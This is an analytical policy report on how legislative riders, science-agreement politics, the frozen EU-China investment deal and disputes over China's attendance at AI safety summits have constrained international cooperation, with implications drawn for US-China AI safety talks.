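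The US and China have had some contact on space under the rider, though none of it led to a joint mission. Payload therefore goes slightly too far in writing that the rider has completely stalled talk of cooperation between the two space agencies. In 2019 NASA coordinated with its Chinese counterpart so that an American lunar orbiter could observe a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon. In early 2021 the agencies exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of a collision. The State Department, which the rider does not name, opened a civil space dialogue with China in 2015. In 2017 a Beijing university got an experiment onto the International Space Station by paying a private American company to carry it.

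NASA has used the exception for Moon rocks. China's Chang'e-5 probe brought back 1.7 kilograms of lunar material in December 2020, and in 2023, after notifying Congress, NASA told the researchers it funds that they could apply to study it. In April 2025 China's space agency named Brown University and Stony Brook University among the foreign institutions that would borrow samples. So the exception can work for a single, well-defined loan of material from China, but it has done much less for ongoing projects. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that the paperwork "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects", however useful they might be.

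### Whether the ban protected American technology

At a debate in Washington in late 2025, reported by Payload, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies defended the rider, arguing that China's space programme is bound up with its military, even at universities. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that US arms-export rules already stop sensitive technology from reaching China. Those rules existed long before 2011, so the rider's added effect was to stop the conversations and joint projects through which engineers might pass on know-how informally. This plausibly kept something from China, but nobody has measured how much.

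Some of the ban's supporters don't think it has worked well. The Washington Examiner editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) complains that this has gone on "for far too long" and calls for strict enforcement. China has meanwhile landed a rover on Mars and brought back the first samples from the Moon's far side. The ban did not prevent these missions, though China might have progressed faster with cooperation.

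China had planned its own space station before the 2011 ban, although critics often go further and claim that the ban pushed China into building one. The full headline of Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) states that China was shut out after the 2011 rider, "so it built its own". China's leaders approved a crewed space programme with a station as its final stage in 1992, and they approved the station project in 2010. China launched its first small test laboratory in September 2011, five months after Wolf's rider became law, so the laboratory must have been nearly finished when the rider passed. The United States also hadn't invited China onto the international station before 2011.

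The rider did end a chance to cooperate. In November 2009 Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, agreed to start talks on human spaceflight, and Bolden went to China to discuss it in October 2010. If those talks had continued, China might have had its own station and also taken part in the international one. The International Space Station is due to retire around 2030, and Space Daily notes that if no commercial successor is ready, the Chinese station could be the only permanently crewed outpost in orbit. The United States would then have almost no working relationship with the agency that runs it.

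### The science agreement of 1979

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) calls it the first major agreement between the two governments. It is an executive agreement that sets terms for cooperation but doesn't require any particular research. About 30 protocols between individual agencies and 40 further agreements come under it, on subjects such as farming, health and nuclear safety. OSTP manages it for the United States, which is why Wolf's rider affected Holdren so quickly.

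The agreement needed renewing about every five years, and by 2023 renewal was no longer routine. Critics could point out that American patent officials had identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement, which China had commercialised without benefit to American firms. China had also reportedly withheld flu strains needed for American vaccines. Defenders could cite joint research that, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, helped prevent millions of birth defects and improved the seasonal flu vaccine.

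The agreement was due to expire on 27 August 2023. Two months earlier, ten House Republicans led by Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the Select Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken urging him to let it lapse, without asking for revised terms. They argued that China used joint research to strengthen its military. One of their examples was a 2018 project under the agreement in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched instrumented balloons. A Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States a few months before the letter. In August two Stanford physicists sent Biden a letter supporting renewal, and more than a thousand academics signed it.

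The Biden administration extended the agreement for six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. The agreement lapsed when the second extension ran out on 27 August 2024. The two governments signed a renewal on 13 December 2024, five weeks before Biden left office, and backdated it to August.

*China, US Renew Science Pact for Another Five Years* (Gao, 2024), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, attributes the short extensions to divided opinion in the United States. The Congressional Research Service says the extensions gave negotiators time to work out new terms. Both can be true, since the negotiators were seeking terms that would answer the objectors' complaints. Beijing's own actions had prompted many of those complaints. A 2021 data security law made it harder for foreigners to work with Chinese data, and American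 scholars had become afraid that the Chinese authorities might detain them or stop them from leaving the country.

### What the renewal cut

The United States sought all the main changes, according to CSIS. The new agreement covers only work between the two governments in the hard sciences, whereas the old one also encouraged cooperation among universities and students, in any field of scholarship. The new agreement commits each side not to arbitrarily detain or intimidate visiting researchers, and an annex sets out rules for sharing data on equal terms. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a blog about Chinese intellectual property law, adds that American agencies must now clear technological projects within their own government first. The post describes the result as "a narrow and weak bridge" but better than no agreement.

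The agreement leaves out AI along with other sensitive technologies. The State Department said it "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), and the White House's list of such technologies, updated in February 2024, includes AI. An official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement still covers. The word "development" leaves some doubt about whether safety research is excluded, because studying how a model fails is not the same as building one. But the techniques overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. That overlap would give an official an easy reason to refuse to clear a safety project.

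CSIS offers two explanations for the narrower scope. The Biden administration may have wanted to promise only what governments control, or to blunt opposition at home. No public evidence shows which mattered more. The administration was also tightening controls on chips at the time, so it had reasons to keep AI out apart from what Gallagher's group wrote. The objections probably made a narrower agreement more attractive, but they weren't the only reason for it.

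Narrowing the agreement didn't satisfy those who objected in principle either, as one would expect. The renewal drew protests, and The Washington Times (2024) stressed that it came despite complaints about technology theft and state-linked hacking. The changes were useful mainly for persuading people without principled objections.

Some members also tried to give Congress a formal role. Two bills, S. 2894 and H.R. 5245, would have made the State Department notify Congress 30 days before it entered, renewed or extended a science agreement with China. Neither had become law when the renewal was signed. The notice would have given opponents time to organise, but it would not have let Congress block the agreement. Congress had once required reports every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military, but it repealed that requirement in 2016.

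The agreement runs until August 2029 but supports little in practice. CSIS described cooperation between the two governments in 2025 as "highly constrained", and the China IPR blog noted press reports in April 2025 that the State Department would close the office that handles such agreements. Xinhua's list of results from the September 2026 summit doesn't mention the science agreement.

AI diplomacy went ahead without relying on the science agreement. The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, during the agreement's second short extension, and Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons that November, after it had lapsed. Because the agreement left out AI, officials had to discuss AI elsewhere, and any joint AI project would need its own framework for protecting researchers and sharing data.

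### Two ways of blocking cooperation

Wolf's method required only a well-placed subcommittee chair and a bill that had to pass. Gallagher's group relied on an expiry date, because an administration has to defend an agreement in public when it is about to lapse. Wolf's method had the more durable result, since it stopped most cooperation at once and has outlasted three changes of president. Gallagher's group left the decision with the administration, which used the delay to negotiate a text it found easier to defend.

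Narrowing the scope of an AI agreement could do as much damage as a ban. The science agreement excludes AI but still covers earthquakes, influenza and crop pests. If negotiators removed everything sensitive from an agreement about frontier models, very little would be left to agree on.

Riders can also protect cooperation. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would stop researchers from using federal grants for work with China and many other countries, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. The law firm Dorsey describes the rule as an expansion of the Wolf Amendment. Zhang sees little resemblance, because the rule would cover multilateral projects, which the amendment did not restrict, and would apply to grants rather than to all of an agency's spending. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US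 scientists* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that the rule, unlike the amendment, needs no vote in Congress.

Nearly half a million people and organisations commented on the rule. The Post examined 50,000 of the comments and found that about 88 per cent were negative. The American Institute of Physics reports that Democrats in both chambers opposed the rule and that Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked for several sections to be withdrawn. The stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September blocks OMB from completing the rule until 11 December, according to AIBS's *Next Step on the OMB Grants Rule* (2026). If the rule then takes effect, American academics with federal grants could not spend them on AI safety research with Chinese colleagues, even while their government held talks with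 Beijing on the same subject.

### What such a rider would do to AI safety talks

A rider like Wolf's already covers OSTP, one of the offices most involved. Its director, Michael Kratsios, speaks for the White House on AI policy. In testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), he said that Trump had made global dominance in AI a mandate for his time in the post. If Kratsios led talks on AI with Chinese officials, he would be in the same legal position as Holdren. The Justice Department's 2011 opinion would support him, but the GAO could find that he had broken the law unless he used the exception or Congress had authorised the talks.

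Congress could extend the ban by naming a few more agencies in it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, is funded through the same annual bill as NASA and OSTP. The State and Treasury departments are funded through other bills, so a rider in this one would not cover them. A 2025 Senate bill to ban AI collaboration with China would restrict far more than agency spending.

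If the rider covered the Commerce Department's testers, American and Chinese diplomats could still meet and exchange views, which is all that the September list promises for the AI dialogue. The rider would become an obstacle if they wanted specialists to work together, for example by running the same test for dangerous abilities on an American and a Chinese model and comparing the results. Such work would carry out an agreement, and even the Justice Department accepts that Congress can refuse to fund that. Because the ban extends to Chinese-owned companies, the American testers also could not arrange the work directly with a developer such as DeepSeek.

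The exception would be of little use for AI safety work. A test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid produces information that bears on national security, and no careful official could certify that sharing it carried no risk. Officials might approve some safety work, such as agreeing on definitions or exchanging papers that are already public, but this work has the least need for a government channel.

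The incident channel would raise a different problem. A warning from one government to another is diplomacy, so the president could probably send it regardless of the rider. But someone has to staff the line, judge whether an incoming message is credible and pass technical details to the people who can act on them. If a covered agency did that work, its lawyers would have to decide which parts counted as diplomacy. The agency could not wait out the 30 days' notice that a certificate requires while an AI system was spreading through hospital networks. The two governments could avoid this by giving the job to a department the rider doesn't cover. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement on the summit as light on details, and neither that report nor Xinhua's list names the office that will answer on either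 side.

Multilateral work would remain legal under Wolf's wording, so American and Chinese testers could take part in an exercise organised by a third country. But the 2013 conference suggests that officials might still refuse to allow it, because approving a meeting with Chinese scientists risks an investigation by Congress, while refusing one carries very little risk.

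## The EU–China investment agreement and its suspension by the European Parliament

In May 2021 the European Parliament stopped a large agreement with China, the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment, by refusing to consider it. EU and Chinese negotiators had settled the agreement less than five months earlier. Members said they froze it because of China's restrictions on the Parliament. China has since lifted those restrictions, but the agreement is still not in force.

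### What the agreement offered each side

European companies had long complained that China restricted their investments more than Europe restricted Chinese ones. When the talks began in January 2014, China accounted for only 2.1 per cent of EU direct investment abroad, according to CSIS's *The Rise and Demise of the EU-China Investment Agreement*, a study of the debate in Germany. The agreement would have replaced 25 older treaties between China and individual EU countries with one set of rules, according to Grieger's (2021) briefing for the Parliament, *EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment*.

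The European Commission announced the deal on 30 December 2020 in *EU and China reach agreement in principle on investment* (2020), saying that China had promised EU investors more access to its market than ever before. CSIS found that most of this access already existed. The agreement would mainly have made it harder for China to withdraw it. The competition rules were more popular with European businesses. China agreed to stop forcing foreign firms to hand over technology, to disclose its subsidies to service industries, and to make state-owned companies buy and sell on commercial terms. Some analysts doubted that China would comply, given its record on similar promises.

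China also promised "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify two International Labour Organization conventions against forced labour, but gave no date. EU negotiators presented this as progress, because at the start of 2020 Beijing had reportedly refused to promise anything on the subject.

Chinese companies were investing more abroad, and Beijing wanted legal protection for their access to Europe. It also wanted a deal before Joe Biden, who planned to work with allies on China, became US president. Xi Jinping personally offered new concessions in the last months of 2020. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, also wanted to finish quickly, because Germany's six-month EU presidency ended on 31 December.

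### Objections before the sanctions

Thirteen days before the deal, the Parliament passed a resolution on the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region of western China. In January 2021 it passed another, on Hong Kong, in which it criticised the rush to an agreement and warned that members would consider human rights when deciding whether to approve it. Reinhard Bütikofer, a German Green who chaired the Parliament's delegation for relations with China, had already questioned the haste right after the deal.

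Human rights groups focused on forced labour. They wanted commitments that the EU could enforce, because a promise to make efforts towards ratification would let China go on indefinitely without ratifying anything. Norbert Röttgen, who chaired the German parliament's foreign affairs committee and belonged to Merkel's party, said that approving such a text would mean forced labour was "implicitly accepted".

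Most of these objections were conditional. CSIS found that no major German party opposed the agreement outright. The Greens and the Free Democrats, a pro-business party, opposed ratifying the existing text, and many of their politicians wanted China to accept a deadline for ratifying the labour conventions. The Free Democrats published 12 demands in June 2021, which they presented as a way to revive the deal. Margarete Bause, the Greens' human rights spokeswoman in the German parliament, came closer to objecting in principle when she called the agreement a "mistake" because of the human rights situation in China. Katja Leikert, a senior Christian Democrat, thought it "naïve" to expect an investment agreement to change China's political system.

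Biden's advisers were worried about the timing. Eight days before the deal, Jake Sullivan, the incoming national security adviser, said the new team would "welcome early consultations with our European partners" on China's economic practices. He was asking the Europeans to wait, but they went ahead. Jürgen Trittin, a prominent German Green, saw nothing wrong with this, since the United States had recently won its own economic concessions from Beijing. The incoming administration could not veto the agreement, and nothing suggests that Sullivan's request changed any votes in the Parliament.

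### From March to May 2021

On 22 March 2021 EU foreign ministers imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and on the police bureau that runs detention centres in Xinjiang. China announced its own sanctions moments later. The Parliament listed the targets in European Parliament's *Chinese countersanctions on EU entities and MEPs and MPs* (2021). They were ten people and four organisations:

- five members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including Bütikofer;
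- three members of national parliaments, from the Netherlands, Belgium and Lithuania;
- two scholars, Adrian Zenz and Björn Jerdén;
- the Parliament's human rights subcommittee;
- the EU's Political and Security Committee, on which ambassadors from all 27 member governments sit;
- MERICS, a German think tank that specialises in China, and a Danish foundation, the Alliance of Democracies.

China barred the ten and their families from entering the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau, and barred them and institutions associated with them from doing business with China.

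If Beijing wanted to save the agreement, it chose its targets badly. The five sanctioned MEPs came from four political groups, including the two largest, and one of them, Michael Gahler, belonged to Merkel's party. China also sanctioned the Political and Security Committee, which punished the diplomats of governments that had supported the deal. Bütikofer said that Beijing badly wanted the agreement but had "miscalculated" (Bermingham, *EU-China investment deal on hold as MEPs vote to halt talks*).

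The European Commission, the EU's executive, stepped back first. Early in May its trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said he would stop actively pursuing ratification. On 20 May the Parliament voted for the freeze by 599 to 30, with 58 abstentions. Five political groups, from the Greens to the nationalist right, had put forward the text, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament warns it will not consider investment agreement*.

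The resolution declared that consideration of the agreement had "justifiably been frozen" and demanded that China lift the sanctions before the Parliament would deal with it. Members also expected the Commission to consult them before taking any step towards signing, and called on it to use the debate over the agreement as leverage on human rights. Lifting the sanctions would not guarantee approval. The demand was "without prejudice to the final outcome", and members reserved the right to consider human rights in China, including Hong Kong, when they voted on the agreement.

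*EU Parliament passes resolution on the "freezing" of the China investment deal* (O'Kane 2021) points out that the resolution was not binding. But the EU could not conclude the agreement without the Parliament's consent, and 87 per cent of the members taking part had just voted not to discuss giving it. The Commission therefore had no reason to send them the text. The EU and China never signed the agreement, although press reports sometimes say they did.

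Beijing rejected the demand and called its sanctions a "just reaction" to the EU's, according to the state newspaper China Daily (Chen, 2021, *China says sanctions are 'just reaction' to EU moves*).

### Whether the Parliament objected in principle

Several members who led the freeze were willing to approve an agreement with China. Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chairs the trade committee, had argued that a trade and investment agreement offers a chance for dialogue and gradual change. In a statement on his website, *EU lawmakers back freezing China investment deal over sanctions spat*, he said the agreement was "on ice" and would stay frozen until China withdrew its sanctions on MEPs. Iuliu Winkler, a Romanian Christian Democrat who drafted the trade committee's opinion on China policy, supported the agreement but would not ratify it under sanctions, Agence Europe reported.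 The committee adopted his draft in June by 38 votes to none.

The agreement faced obstacles besides the sanctions. At a committee meeting five days after the vote, members said the EU also needed stronger defences against Chinese economic power, according to Agence Europe's *EU needs trade defence tools before expanding relations with Beijing, say MEPs*. The 599 members who voted in favour therefore included some who liked the agreement, some who wanted a better one and, presumably, some who wanted none at all. Because of the sanctions, they could all vote for the same text without settling their differences.

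The Parliament has since treated the United States similarly. Euronews' *EU lawmakers freeze EU-US trade deal after Trump tariff threat* (2026) reported that in January 2026 MEPs froze work on a trade deal with Washington after Donald Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. They resumed work in February. They had agreed that the EU should be able to suspend the tariff cuts if the United States threatened the territorial integrity of a member state, according to the European Parliament's *EU-US trade legislation*. The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, according to Eunews (2026). MEPs will evidently hold up a trade agreement over an unrelated dispute even when the other party is an ally. This is further evidence that the 2021 freeze was mainly about what China had done to the Parliament.

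It is impossible to know how MEPs would have voted if China had not retaliated. The agreement had Merkel's support and no organised opposition in the two largest German parties, but many MEPs disliked its labour terms and might have forced the Commission to ask Beijing for more. The objectors had therefore put the agreement at some risk by March. Beijing's retaliation then caused the freeze by giving the agreement's supporters a reason to join the objectors. The objectors contributed indirectly, because the Parliament had urged the EU to impose the kind of sanctions on Xinjiang officials that Beijing retaliated against. But there is no sign that they sought sanctions to provoke Beijing and sink the deal.

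### After China lifted its restrictions

At the end of April 2025, the Parliament announced that China was lifting its restrictions on MEPs and the human rights subcommittee. That met the condition as Lange had stated it, but the resolution had also demanded an end to sanctions on national legislators, scholars and think tanks.

Beijing hoped that Trump's tariffs would push the EU back towards the agreement. But in May 2025 an EU trade official said there was "absolutely no intention" of reopening it, according to Kumar's *Trump or not, the EU has no plans to revive 2020 investment*. Even the EU's chamber of commerce in China thought the text would need significant updates, its secretary general told Porylo in *China Agreement Would Need Overhaul*. Chinese policy advisers by then expected narrower cooperation, in fields such as green industry and AI, according to MNI's *China, EU CAI Hopes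 Fade, Focus Shifts To Green, AI*.

The officials who turned Beijing down worked for the Commission, which had negotiated the agreement but was now worried about subsidised Chinese exports. The EU's deficit in goods trade with China reached €359.9 billion in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Lange Calls for a Wider EU-China Trade Deal Including Investment* (2026), and an investment agreement would have done little to reduce it. Bermingham's *China-EU investment deal should stay in ‘deep freezer’, outgoing trade chief warns* reports that Sabine Weyand, the Commission's top trade official, told the Parliament in May 2026 that the deal was from "another time and for another China". She compared it to food that has been in the deep freezer too long to go back on the table.

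Governments were divided over a new deal. Germany had reportedly rebuffed Beijing in February 2026, but in April its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, embraced the idea of free-trade talks. Elina Valtonen, the Finnish foreign minister, said China's closeness to Russia would be a "disqualifying factor". This had not been a prominent objection in early 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

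The Parliament resumed contact with China after the sanctions ended but did not soften its criticism. On 8 May 2025, days after the sanctions ended, members condemned China's policies in Tibet by 478 votes to 30, according to the European Parliament's *EP resolutions*. A year later, an official delegation held its first meeting in China since the end of the sanctions. Its members raised the cases of three prisoners and warned that the EU would have to protect itself against subsidised overproduction, according to a European Parliament statement (2026).

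On 7 October 2026 the Parliament called for a tougher China policy by 454 votes to 86, with 110 abstentions. Hilde Vautmans, the Belgian liberal who drafted the text, had said in 2021 that the agreement should stay frozen as long as the sanctions remained in place. Von Ondarza (2026) finds in *A vote on EU-China lays bare shifting divisions* that the centre-right, which used to resist tough trade measures, now firmly supports them, while about half of the centre-left abstained.

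Two weeks after that vote, Lange called for a broad new agreement with China and suggested revisiting the investment terms of the old one. 熊 (2026), in *欧洲议会贸易委员会主席重提中欧贸易协定*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, notes that it is unclear whether he wants to reopen the whole text, and that many people think it would need renegotiating. The same month, EU leaders authorised the Commission to use import quotas to protect the chemical and machinery industries. As of early December 2026, the investment agreement remains unsigned, with no date for a vote.

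### How one dispute can hold up another agreement

The conditional objections of 2021 had much the same result as a refusal in principle. China took four years to meet the condition that mattered most to the Parliament, and by then the Commission had lost interest and critics had found new grounds for opposing the deal. The Parliament had no deadline and never had to reject the agreement in a vote.

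A delay of that length would damage an AI agreement even more. An agreement settled in December 2020 would have predated ChatGPT by almost two years. By 2025, its definitions of dangerous systems would probably have been useless, even if both governments still wanted the deal.

The European Parliament must consent to binding agreements in fields where it makes EU law jointly with the member governments, so it would probably have to approve one on subjects covered by the EU's AI Act. Neither the Parliament nor the US Congress has to approve an exchange of views or a non-binding promise.

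Where legislators have a vote, an AI agreement could fail because of events that have nothing to do with AI, such as a new round of arrests in Hong Kong. Beijing controls part of this risk. In 2020 it sanctioned Tom Cotton and several other members of Congress who were already among its harshest critics, so it probably lost few potential votes. In Europe, however, it sanctioned members of the groups whose support the investment agreement needed. A suspension clause like the one MEPs obtained in the EU's deal with the United States might reassure some legislators, because their government could stop applying an agreement if the other side threatened them. Such a clause would suit tariffs better than AI safety, though. The EU can reimpose a tariff, but a government that suspended an incident channel during a political dispute would lose the warnings when mistrust was highest.

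## The dispute over China's place at the AI summits

The European Parliament could hold up the investment agreement because the EU needed its consent. No legislature had to approve anything at the AI summits that began in Britain in November 2023, so politicians who did not want China there could only press the host to withdraw the invitation. They failed, but Britain did keep China out of one of the meetings, on testing AI models, and that exclusion has lasted.

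### How Britain came to invite China

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023, his office said only that it would invite like-minded countries, which suggested that China would not be invited. The first public complaints came from people who wanted China there, as Devlin reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (2023). Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative chair of the House of Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and said the rules needed everyone's support from the start. Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to learn more about what Chinese AI could do and to seek common standards.

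Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a London venture capital firm, cited reports that the United States, the EU and Japan objected to Chinese attendance. A contributor to *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from the London defence think tank RUSI, also named Japan as an opponent.

In September the press revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. News of the arrest strengthened Conservative demands for a harder line, but James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation the week after it broke. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field, HuffPost UK reported.

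### The objections and the reply

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected in principle to China's attendance, whatever the agenda. He said China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak". Beijing had sanctioned him in March 2021, the same week it sanctioned members of the European Parliament.

Duncan Smith was British co-chair (Hudson Institute, 2020) of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), a network of legislators from democratic countries. In its founding statement, IPAC complained that countries that stood up to Beijing had done so alone, and asked democracies to coordinate their response. That is a milder demand than refusing to meet Chinese officials, so a member could accept the statement and still support inviting China, provided the democracies settled their own position first.

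Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him a week before the summit that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China and asked him to reconsider. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports her argument that Beijing used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of state control. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", she wrote, given its attitude to international law. She added that the concerns that led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should also have guided the guest list.

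She also objected on principle, because she thought China would break whatever it signed. The comparison with Huawei was weaker, because a delegate at a conference hears only what the host chooses to discuss, while a supplier of network equipment gains a lasting position inside a country's infrastructure. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, made much the same point in City AM's *UK minister*. He said the summit was about safety, not technical advances, which Britain "would not want to share with anybody but our allies".

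Air Street Press made a longer case against China. It argued that Beijing regulates AI mainly to keep political control, citing rules that require generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values". It also argued that China had broken the market-opening promises it made on joining the World Trade Organization. Finally, it said it was reckless to invite an adversary before the democracies had agreed among themselves whether they were trying to prevent catastrophes, make AI fairer or spread access to it. This last argument would lapse once the democracies had a common position.

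Some critics of Beijing supported Sunak. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy, thought China might study what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had begun. Sunak said inviting China had not been easy, but there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading powers.

### Two meetings on the second day

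China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. On the first day, 1 November, he said Beijing was ready to work more closely with others on a "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). On the second day he did not appear in the group photograph or at any public event. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions where like-minded countries worked together.

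Forrest and Devlin had written beforehand that Chinese officials would not be invited to the second day, but Wu did attend a meeting that day, as his ministry told Reuters in a report carried by the Indonesian business newspaper Kontan (Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*). Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the arrangement to MPs a week later, in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one meeting for ministers from every country, in which China took a full part. Sunak chaired the other, which dealt with testing and which Clifford called "like-mindeds-only".

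The summit's most practical result came from the second meeting, where ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security and public safety, before and after release. The governments also planned to work towards shared testing methods and to share results where they could do so securely. China is not among the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

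The Reuters report left the impression that China had declined to back the testing plan. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Britain had never intended to include China in that discussion. One reason, he said, was that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western companies had none inside it, so each side's governments had different firms to test. The other was that the testing was intrusive and suited countries with similar values and a long history of working together on security.

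Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee who thought the invitation sensible, pointed out that the separation between the markets might not last. It did not, and by 2026 the House Select Committee on China was complaining that American companies had built Chinese open-weight models into their products. Clifford's first reason is therefore much weaker now, though his second is not. He thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, but hoped the standards might converge.

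Truss's letter cannot have caused this division. Clifford said that officials had settled it early, and Sunak's office had wanted a like-minded gathering since June. Allied governments probably had more influence than Conservative backbenchers. Most of the companies at the testing session were American, so a plan that Washington disliked would have achieved little. But the evidence that allies objected is second-hand, and none of it shows that they demanded a separate session.

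### What China signed

China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure to control them, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies in response. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) allows those policies to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

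Clifford told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. It was a loose political commitment to build understanding and adopt whatever policies suited each government. Truss had warned that China would not keep its word, but a promise this loose would be hard to break. That made the declaration safe to sign with China but also limited its value.

Ministers treated China's signature as an answer to the critics. Sunak told reporters that those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought China would never agree to anything were all wrong, Kontan reported. Donelan told the Commons that sceptics had predicted China would not come, then that it would not sign, then that it would not agree to keep collaborating, and that it had done all three, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). This argument answered those who had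 doubted that Beijing would take part, but not Truss and Duncan Smith, who had said that Britain should not want it to.

All the countries at the ministers' meeting that Wu attended backed a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel of experts nominated by governments. It became the International AI Safety Report, and China nominated a member of the panel. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the invitation to China "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

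### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the same division. The leaders met first, and ministers from the wider group met the next day. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts followed the Bletchley guest list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

China attended the AI Seoul Summit but signed less than it had in Britain. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. China is not among the 27 countries that, with the EU, issued the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Western objectors are unlikely to be the reason, since the hosts had invited China to the meeting that produced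 the statement. Beijing presumably chose not to sign, for reasons it has not made clear.

France dropped the British format at the February 2025 Paris summit, which India co-chaired. The Chinese vice-premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi Jinping's special representative, and China signed the closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI along with about 60 other parties. This time the United States and Britain did not sign.

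In his Paris speech, Vice President J.D. Vance warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes, saying that such partnerships never brought long-term benefits. Without naming China, he said these regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. He mentioned cheap, heavily subsidized cameras and 5G equipment, and said that a country that bought them was "chaining" itself to "an authoritarian master".

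Vance objected to a kind of government, so better terms would not have satisfied him. But he was talking about buying technology, and the Paris declaration did not require anyone to buy anything. Washington published no detailed explanation for refusing to sign. The rest of Vance's speech came closest to one. In it he attacked heavy regulation, especially European regulation, and said too much of it could kill the industry. Those complaints would have applied to the declaration even if China had not taken part.

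Britain's reasons were almost the opposite of Vance's, since it wanted more substance on governance and he wanted less regulation. Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, had to explain the government's reasons after a question in the House of Lords. In a letter that did not mention China, Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security.

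At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, a general text calling for secure and trustworthy AI. The same American administration had refused to sign in Paris, so its willingness to join China this time suggests that China's signature was not the reason for that refusal. In a speech at the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

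### The UN bodies and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In 2024 the United States and China each backed the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies without a vote. One is a panel of 40 scientists who summarise the evidence on AI each year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others, which first took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside two other UN gatherings on technology. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments, called that week the largest concentration of international AI governance activity so far (IPU (2026)).

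The Trump administration opposed both the panel and the broader idea behind it. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

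China's influence does not explain the American vote, since the panel's job is to assess research and it has two Chinese members and two Americans. The administration also withheld its support from the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, which began as a British project. Seven months after the vote, it agreed to hold its own AI dialogue with Beijing. In these cases, it seems to object to global bodies more than to dealing with China.

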